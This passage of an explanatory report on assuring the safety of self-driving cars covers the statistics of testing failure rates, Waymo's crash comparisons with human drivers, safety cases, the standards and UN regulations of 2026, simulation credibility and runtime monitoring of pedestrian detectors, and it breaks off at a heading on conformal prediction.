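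The second idea has an equivalent in cars. If a camera detector and a radar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in situations where the radar also misses the pedestrian, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure by testing, engineers would need about three million encounters without a joint miss, the same number they would need to test the pair as a single system. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could neither demonstrate independence by experiment at such low failure rates nor simply assume it.

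Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose someone has no information at first and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight is about 1%, far higher than aviation allows.

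In practice, an assessor starts with some information, such as how carefully the engineers worked. Strigini recalls that in the aviation example, the limited operation before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence the assessor already had. He and Littlewood also doubted that the other evidence could justify that confidence. Most types of large airliner have turned out safe, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

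### Adding a prior belief

The prior belief can greatly change the answer, but few engineers could honestly say how plausible every possible failure rate is. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief. The calculation then uses the least favourable complete belief consistent with it.

In a simple version, an assessor chooses a target p and a better rate ε, and states the probability θ, before any test driving, that the car's true rate is ε or lower. The least favourable belief puts probability θ at exactly ε. It puts all the rest just above p, where the car misses the target but is as hard as possible to catch in a test. After n failure-free miles, Bayes's rule gives the lowest confidence consistent with the original statement:

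confidence that the rate is at most p = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for n shows how much the prior belief reduces the driving required. In the table, p is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of p.

| Prior probability that the car is at least ten times safer than the target | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
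| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strigini and his colleagues have reworked the RAND problem to ask how much driving can add to earlier confidence, which he considers more realistic because no developer puts a car on the road without precautions. An assessor who is already 90% sure needs 72% fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who is 50% sure needs slightly more than 275 million. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the Bayesian one is a probability about the car being assessed and Kalra and Paddock's describes the test. Strigini stresses that the final confidence still depends heavily on the initial confidence, θ. Most of the work is therefore in justifying θ with evidence from design, analysis and simulation, which somebody has to judge credible before deployment.

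For conventional software that may be correct, the assessor can set ε to zero. This is useful over long periods, since someone who is 90% sure that a program is perfect can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail. A learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, is unlikely to be perfect, as Bensalem and colleagues argue, so its ε has to stay above zero. Even a car with a tenth of the death rate of human drivers would have only about a one-in-three chance of completing a billion miles without a death.

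### Failures that nobody has seen yet

When a known failure occurs, developers find the cause, retrain the network and release a new version. Subtracting every corrected failure from the record does not account for the failures that have not happened yet.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and its detector makes 100 dangerous misses. Engineers sort the misses by cause and find that five causes, including low sun, account for 76 of them. The other 24 each have a cause that appeared only once, such as a person in a mascot costume or someone carrying a mattress. The engineers then fix the detector so that none of these 29 causes leads to another miss.

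Alan Turing devised a way to estimate what remains during his wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

This works because each mile in the record can be treated as if it were new and compared with the rest. A mile with a miss caused by low sun would not have been a surprise, because other miles contain the same kind of miss. The mile with the mascot would have been, because no other mile contains one like it. Of the 10 million miles, 24 would have been surprises in this sense, so the estimated rate of new kinds of miss is 24 per 10 million miles, or 2.4 per million. The original rate of all misses was 10 per million, so correcting every known cause has reduced it by 76%. The remaining 24% comes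 from causes nobody has identified.

The estimate depends on how the engineers sort the misses. If they grouped the mascot and the mattress under one cause, "unusual outline", fewer causes would appear only once and the estimate would be lower. The formula also gives zero for a fleet that has had no failures, which is far too optimistic, so the rule of three is safer in that case.

### Software updates, new cities and shared causes

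All these calculations assume that future miles will resemble past ones, but software updates can weaken that assumption. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. If it replaced its software every four weeks, each version would cover about 16 million miles. Even without a death, that distance would support only a claim that the version's death rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate.

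Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions. It argues that dividing them would weaken the statistics, and that road-safety researchers routinely pool data on emergency-braking systems from different manufacturers. The pooled data show how the service has affected road safety so far, but they cannot show that a recent update is as good as earlier versions. Waymo relies on a separate review before each release to check that.

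The rate of rare failures is also hard to estimate in a new city. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons because the cars had driven too few miles there. By March 2026 they had driven 5.4 million, and Waymo calculated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Waymo's cars had none, but if they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still have been about a 30% chance of that result. The Atlanta results for airbag deployments and for injuries of any kind were statistically significant, because those events are more common.

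Miles driven by different cars can also fail to be independent. Because the cars share a network, an unusual road layout may cause all those that meet it on the same evening to fail. If failures come in batches of ten, a clean record may only mean that the first batch has not happened yet. For the same average failure rate, batches are ten times rarer than single failures would be, so a developer needs 2.75 billion clean miles instead of 275 million to rule out that rate.

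### A driverless fleet compared with human drivers

Waymo also publishes the largest comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers. The latest edition, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

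The Waymo and human rates both count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo's rate look nearly twice as high relative to the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
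|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo plots its confidence intervals on charts. The intervals in the table are recalculated from its published rates, assuming the human rate is known exactly. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

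Reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was only 48%, and in many of these a human driver may have run into the Waymo car.

The method has passed peer review, although each new edition has not. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier journal papers that used the method, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The first found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, which is close to the present figure.

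Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made an independent comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines*. They read the narratives of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The judgements were subjective, and the mileage figures came from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

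The 64 crashes are too few to give precise rates for smaller groups. Three involved cyclists, which gives a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo could therefore be much safer for cyclists than human drivers are, or much more dangerous. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes.

The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's distance, and a fleet only as safe as those drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

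At the same rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Zero or one would be hard to attribute to chance, but two would not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. This is a rough guide because the mix of cities has changed. Waymo's comparison groups fatal crashes with serious injuries because, it says, it has too few miles for a significant result on fatal crashes alone. Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is indirect, and its value depends on how realistic the simulations are.

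### Disputes over the benchmark

The confidence intervals cover only chance variation in the number of crashes, not uncertainty about the benchmark, which can matter more. The human rate for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.49 in the IIHS study. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busier districts where its cars operate, while the IIHS researchers used uncorrected police data for whole urban areas. The IIHS researchers also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes as injury crashes, which gave the company a rate of 0.28 instead of 0.67. The resulting reductions are almost the same, at 82% and 81%. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the IIHS figure of 1.49 would shrink the reduction to 55%. That comparison would be unfair, because it would apply a broad definition to Waymo and a narrow one to human drivers, but it shows how much the estimate depends on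 matching the definitions.

The correction for unreported injuries matters less. Without it, Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%.

Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for the latest generation of human-driven cars. The age of the human-driven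 cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads with the drivers who actually use them. Teoh and colleagues consider that a legitimate aim, but think it is also legitimate to ask how well a person could drive. They warn that a crash rate below the human one does not make a service "safe". Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. If no crash involved more than one of these factors, and the same shares applied to serious-injury crashes in Waymo's cities, removing them would leave about 27 expected crashes against Waymo's three, a smaller but still large advantage.

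Unlike human-driven cars, Waymo's cars can also crash with nobody inside to be injured. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was on board in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes, although they probably explain some of it.

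Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, believes overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Such figures do hide individual cases. For example, the Santa Monica collision, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, counts as one of fewer than 200 injury crashes, and the total doesn't show whether the same software would do it again.

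## Building and judging a safety case before deployment

A new fleet of self-driving cars has no long driving record, so the decision to let its first cars carry passengers has to rest on other evidence. Developers increasingly organise that evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method spread in Britain after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator explain to a regulator why its platform was safe, instead of only showing that it had followed a list of rules.

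### From the top claim to the decision

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one district of a city. Its *top claim* is that the taxis are acceptably safe to carry passengers there. The claim means little without operating conditions, so the company specifies streets with speed limits up to 30 miles an hour, day or night, in any weather except snow and dense fog.

Engineers then list the hazards. A common method is to take each function and ask what happens if it acts too late, too early, too strongly or not at all. Braking too late could kill a pedestrian, while braking for no reason could cause a rear-end collision. For each hazard, they write a sub-claim, for instance that the taxi stops for people in its path. They keep dividing the sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly.

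An *argument* connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians in a set of recorded encounters. This supports a claim about how the taxis will perform only if the recorded encounters resemble those on the district's streets, people labelled the recordings correctly, and the taxis run the version of the network that was tested. Engineers write these assumptions down so that a reviewer can challenge them.

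The company should also state its doubts. If it has no recordings of crowds after a football match, for example, it can keep the taxis away from the stadium on match days. It may also suspect that its list of hazards is incomplete, and no restriction on the taxis can fully address that. Finally, a named person with the authority to refuse decides whether to accept the remaining risk and uncertainty. The argument alone can't settle this decision, which also depends on how much harm people should tolerate in return for the service.

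### Dividing a target for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the company decides that, in 10 million miles, the taxi may hit no more than one pedestrian it had room to avoid. Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers have about 3.4 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance, so the limit is roughly 30% of the human rate. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because the human rate includes unavoidable crashes. Recorded driving suggests that someone enters the taxi's path while it still has room to stop about once every 100 miles. At that rate, the taxi would have 100,000 such encounters in 10 million miles and could fail in only one.

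If the camera detector misses the person, a separate runtime monitor can still trigger an emergency stop, which is the fallback. The monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and it reacts to any object in the path, human or not. In either case the brakes have to work. The probability of a collision in one encounter is then at most

d · m + b + r

where d is the probability that the detector misses the person for too long, m is the probability that the monitor also fails *when the detector has missed*, b is the probability that the brakes fail, and r is a reserve for causes that nobody has listed.

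| Part of the taxi | Allowance per encounter |
|---|---|
| Detector misses the person (d) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Monitor fails to trigger the fallback after a miss (m) | 1 in 200 |
| Detector and monitor both fail (d · m) | 5 in a million |
| Brakes fail (b) | 1 in a million |
| Reserve (r) | 4 in a million |
| Total | 10 in a million |

Engineers can feasibly test the allowance for the detector, since the rule of three calls for about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The allowance for the monitor is harder to justify. If engineers measure the monitor's failure rate over all encounters, say 1 in 200, and put that figure into the formula, they are assuming that the monitor fails independently of the detector. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence.

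Heavy rain can blur a camera image and scatter laser light at the same time. If the monitor fails in a tenth of the encounters that the detector misses, both will fail in 100 of every million encounters, which is ten times the limit for the whole taxi. Each device would still meet its own allowance when tested separately. Even if the company used its entire reserve, the monitor could fail in only 0.9% of the encounters that the detector misses.

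To support the figure of 1 in 200, the company needs to observe about 600 detector misses and find that the monitor works after every one. Collecting that many on the road would take about 60 million miles of driving. The company could instead stage misses on a test track, using dummies in dark coats and other conditions in which the detector often fails. This is much faster, but the argument then depends on the staged misses resembling those in the district. Tests without rain, for example, would not show how well the monitor works in rain.

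The same mistake of treating failures as independent can affect the detector's own figure. A coat that is hard to see in one image is usually still hard to see a tenth of a second later. Suppose the detector misses a person in one image out of 20. An engineer who treated the images as independent would calculate that it misses the same person in ten images in a row about once in ten trillion times, which is far too low. The detector's allowance therefore has to come from results for whole encounters, not from multiplying results for single images.

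### What the standards contribute

Engineers can base part of such a case on an existing standard, *ISO 26262*, which deals with hazards from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless taxi's failure to brake for a pedestrian would probably get a D, because no driver can step in. For random hardware failures at level D, the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For software, whose mistakes are not random, it prescribes development methods instead of a failure rate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, credits ISO 26262 with encouraging explicit safety cases and links from each requirement to its tests. In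 the taxi's safety case, ISO 26262 gives the most support to the allowance for the brakes.

*ISO 21448* covers cases such as a detector that works as built but still misses a person. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system, and the unknown ones by searching for new triggering conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that the standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger opening the door in traffic.

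Neither standard explains in detail how to specify or train a network. *ISO/PAS 8800*, published in 2024, does so for road vehicles. Its users turn a requirement on the car, such as stopping for pedestrians, into requirements on the learned component and its data, and then argue that the trained component meets them. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues before reaching the agreement needed for a full standard.

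*AMLAS*, a free method from the University of York (2021), covers the argument itself in more detail. Its six stages are scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template that engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. At the data stage, for example, they have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Balance might mean including a much higher share of wheelchair users than is found on the streets, so that there are enough of them to measure how often the detector misses them.

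*UL 4600* (2020), from the American standards organisation UL, applies to the safety case for the whole vehicle. Phil Koopman was its principal author. It is largely a long list of topics, from sensor cleaning to passenger behaviour, that a safety case must address or justify omitting. Companies choose their own engineering methods, but an independent assessor must examine the case. The list helps companies avoid overlooking hazards, but only the hazards it includes.

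### How much risk to accept

None of these documents gives a death rate at which a taxi may enter service. People use several criteria, and a taxi can pass one and fail another.

British safety law requires employers to make risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a company can fit thermal cameras to its 5,000 taxis for £1,000 each, or £5 million in total, and its engineers estimate that the cameras would prevent two deaths. The British government values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is about £4 million. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation would reject the cameras, but under ALARP the company should fit them, because £5 million is not grossly more than £4 million. The criterion therefore keeps companies under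 pressure to improve safety. Its weak point is the estimate of two deaths, which depends on a residual risk that nobody knows well.

A different criterion compares the taxi with a competent human driver. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, reports that the UN rules adopted in June 2026 use this criterion. It is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, but it requires a definition of competence. An earlier UN regulation on motorway lane-keeping contains a numerical model of a competent driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk when another car cuts in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 30 miles an hour on a dry road, that driver would stop within about 31 metres. If we applied the model to pedestrians, a taxi that hit someone who appeared 35 metres ahead would fail, but it might not if the person appeared 20 metres ahead.

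A good driver also slows down near a school before any child appears, which reaction times do not measure. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, and accepted that they might use either a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objects that nobody can yet measure the human standard objectively, and would rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk". That wording fits existing engineering standards better, but there is no agreed number for "unreasonable" either.

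The third criterion requires only that total harm falls. In a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. Kalra and Groves assumed that people would accept cars that still kill many, and that early deployment would not provoke a reaction that delays better ones.

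A reduction in total harm can hide a transfer of risk. If self-driving taxis prevent ten deaths among car occupants and cause four among pedestrians, they pass a test based on total deaths, even though pedestrians who never chose to ride in one are worse off. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) deals with this by requiring ministers to write safety principles that aim both for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and for better road safety overall.

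### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body usually known as WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two instruments because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries recognise the approval. The 1998 Agreement also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

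| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vehicles | Passenger and goods vehicles, and some light four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Who judges the safety case | The authority that grants the approval | Depends on each country's own system |
| Status in early October 2026 | Not in force; objection period ends about 30 January 2027 | Adopted, but each country has to put it into national law |

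Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, so they do not cover a Level 2 motorway assistant. They leave more to judgement than most vehicle rules do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance figure that every vehicle would have to reach.

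A *safety management system* is the set of responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control risk, from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. If the taxi company's planning team had changed its braking rule without telling the detection team, this system should have caught the change. Auditors examine the management system separately from the vehicle. The draft of early 2026 also required the manufacturer to manage safety requirements throughout its supply chain, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that carmakers often know little about their suppliers' suppliers.

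The same draft required a safety case with a description of the system, a safety concept, and claims backed by arguments and evidence. Manufacturers had to support the case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The rules also cover data recording and reports after deployment.

Even the definitions raised the familiar problem of specifying in advance everything a car might meet. The group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). They postponed the question, noting that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour.

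Outside assessors have the hardest job. Regulation No. 185 sets competence requirements for the authority that grants an approval, but not for the authorities that receive it. A country may therefore admit driverless taxis based on a safety case that its own experts have never examined. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. The Alliance is a lobby with an interest in lighter review, though it supported adopting the global regulation. Its claim is still plausible, because few authorities have ever assessed a driverless car.

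The Alliance also points out that NHTSA has no legal power to approve vehicles before sale. It suggests that the United States use document reviews and audits, and focus on vehicles already on the road. This approach would avoid delays, but the first passengers and pedestrians would depend on the manufacturer's own judgement of its safety case.

UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations (2026) treaty notice for Regulation No. 185, dated 30 July, still describes a draft. The regulation enters into force after six months unless more than a fifth of countries object in that time. WP.29 will probably not vote on the guidance for interpreting both instruments until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive their first applications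 before they have agreed guidance for judging them.

The global regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries are expected to start adopting all or part of it in their own rules, and a country that finds it cannot do so gives WP.29 its reasons in writing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and management systems, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. China, by contrast, published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

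### When to believe a simulation

Simulation is attractive because 60 million miles of driving is far too much for a company that has not yet launched its service. A computer can simulate a pedestrian crossing the same street a million times with different clothes, speeds and lighting. But each result depends on models of how people move, what the camera would record, and how the car would respond to its brakes. An error in any of these models can make the taxi look safer than it is.

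Under UN guidelines that preceded the new instruments, assessors judge a simulation's credibility by asking what it can represent, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the necessary skill, and whether it suits the question at hand. To check accuracy, engineers run the same scenario on a track and in the simulation. Suppose the detector first finds a dummy in a dark coat at 45 metres in the simulation but at 38 metres on the track. The engineers could improve the simulated images, subtract at least seven metres from every simulated detection distance, or use the simulation only for questions that do not depend on images, such as braking distances.

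Such comparisons cover only situations that people can stage safely. Simulation is most useful for situations they can't, such as a child running out between parked cars in heavy rain, but engineers have to assume that it is as accurate for these as it was for the track tests. That assumption is more credible if the simulation correctly predicts the result of a new track test before they run it. A match with old tests is weaker evidence if engineers adjusted the simulation to fit them.

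The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the UN draft covered even the qualifications of individual staff and gave no threshold for sufficient validation. The objection about staff seems weak, because an inexperienced user can get a wrong answer from a good simulator. The missing threshold is a real problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a later UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones still had not settled the levels of credibility, safety margins or assessors' qualifications.

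### Aviation and medicine

Aviation regulators approve software largely by examining how its developers worked. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, the developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercised all of that code. This method does not work for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed *learning assurance* to replace it. Developers first derive requirements for the data from the aircraft's operating conditions, such as the runways, weather and approach angles a landing camera will encounter. They check the data against those requirements, train the network and measure its performance on data they kept out of training. Next, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.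 Finally, they independently verify the data and the training. An assessor can then trace each step from the intended use to the installed network.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. It excludes neural networks that continue to learn in flight, and it does not yet provide a route to approval for passenger aircraft that fly without a human pilot. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing a joint standard for machine-learning components since 2019. The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in 2025, and its first version is for networks that finish learning before they enter service.

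Medical regulators have put more effort into the problem of updates. In the United States, many devices with learned components reach the market after the developer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A significant change normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their expected benefits and risks.

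For example, the developer of a network that looks for eye disease in photographs from four types of camera might plan to add a fifth. The plan would state how many new images the developer will collect, how it will retrain the network, and what accuracy the new version must reach on the fifth camera without getting worse on the other four. If the new version meets those limits, the developer can release it without another submission to the FDA. If not, the developer has to keep the old version or make a new submission. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so the developer could not use the plan to start diagnosing a different disease.

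This lets developers correct weaknesses quickly, but retraining can alter behaviour that the planned tests do not measure. The taxi company faces the same trade-off each time it updates its detector. Fully reassessing every version would delay repairs, but a fixed set of tests might miss a new fault. On a related point, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation found the UN draft unclear about how a manufacturer could make small changes to the operating conditions without certifying the system again. A plan agreed in advance, as in medicine, might be one answer.

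### How safety cases go wrong

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe inside the aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, and it should have identified this danger.

In his 2009 report, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. At the handover, BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making that clear to its customer. Neither the defence ministry's project team nor QinetiQ, its independent adviser, checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave proposed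 keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and closer to the people who operate the equipment.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, even when they work carefully. An engineer who has to defend the taxi's monitor will think of tests that it should pass. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation. Such evidence is hard to obtain because countries and industries differ in so many other ways.

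The Nimrod safety case failed partly because people did the work badly, as defenders of the method can reply. A careful analyst would have noticed hot pipes near fuel. But a method that works only for people who are already sceptical protects poorly against complacency, so the better replies propose changing it.

One change is to write objections into the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby do this in Assurance 2.0, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adopts for cars. A *defeater* is an objection that would undermine a claim if it were true. For the claim that the monitor fails in at most 1 in 200 detector misses, one defeater is that rain affects both sensors. The engineers have to refute it, change the design or record it as an open doubt. Suppose they stage 60 detector misses in heavy rain and the monitor fails in three. That is a rate of 5%,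 ten times the claimed maximum, so they have not refuted the defeater. The company could take the taxis off the road in heavy rain and limit the top claim to the remaining operating conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the detector finds all the pedestrians in 100 encounters. The chance of this is about 90% if its miss rate is 1 in 1,000, as the company claims, but still about 37% if the rate is 1 in 100. The perfect score therefore favours the company's claim over the higher miss rate by a factor of only about 2.5.

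A safety case may leave out objections that its writers did not think of or preferred not to record. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that lawyers in American lawsuits could obtain safety cases and use them against manufacturers. It asks for legal protection so that courts do not treat internal safety analyses as admissions of fault. Such protection could make companies more candid about their doubts, but it could also prevent people injured by their vehicles from learning about those doubts.

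An independent assessor can supply some of the missing objections, especially if the assessor has examined several companies' cases and notices what this one lacks. The Alliance noted that the UN draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the manufacturer, what qualifications the reviewer needed, or who would be responsible if a reviewer approved a system that later proved dangerous. The Alliance would allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, partly to protect trade secrets. The Nimrod's outside adviser did not help, because it approved work it had not properly examined. Besides formal independence, an assessor therefore needs the time and skill to look for defeaters, and must be able to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

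## Detecting trouble during operation and falling back

In the taxi company's safety case, a lidar monitor had to trigger an emergency stop in at least 199 of every 200 encounters in which the camera detector missed a pedestrian. The taxi needs such a monitor because nothing in the detector's output shows that it missed someone. Engineers have several ways to catch such errors while the car is moving, but all of them sometimes miss an error or raise a false alarm. Engineers also have to decide what the car does after an alarm, and every option has risks.

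### Confidence scores and ensembles

The cheapest warning sign is the score that the detector already gives each box. Scores are *calibrated* if they match frequencies, so that 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 really contain what the label says. To check this, engineers run the detector on labelled images kept out of training and sort the boxes into bins by score. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between score and reality:

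error = Σ (n_b / N) · |c_b − s_b|

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, N is the number of all boxes, c_b is the share of correct boxes in the bin and s_b is their average score.

Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern image classifiers were often overconfident, in one case by about 17 percentage points on average. They removed most of the error by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In a choice between two labels, for example, a raw output of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.9, but dividing it by 2.6 first gives 0.7. The National Academies note that engineers need comparatively little data to calibrate a component, as long as the data closely resemble the inputs it will receive in use.

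A detector's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still fail to warn of errors. If 80% of a detector's boxes are correct and every box gets a score of 0.8, the scores are perfectly calibrated but cannot separate correct boxes from incorrect ones. A pedestrian the detector misses has no box and therefore no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a detector's highest score could identify the moments when it had missed a road user. The highest score did worse than chance, probably because those scenes contained more objects and therefore more chances of a high score.

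Another signal is how much the answers differ within an *ensemble*, a group of perhaps five networks trained for the same task and given the same images. If three networks find a pedestrian and two do not, the car can slow down. Disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the training data did not settle the answer. However, if none of the training images showed anyone in a long raincoat, all five networks may miss a woman wearing one, and their agreement will look like confidence. Serban argues in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* that algorithms built from the same constructs share the same weaknesses. When Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on shifted data in 2019, ensembles did best overall, but their calibration also got worse as the shift grew.

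### Conformal prediction

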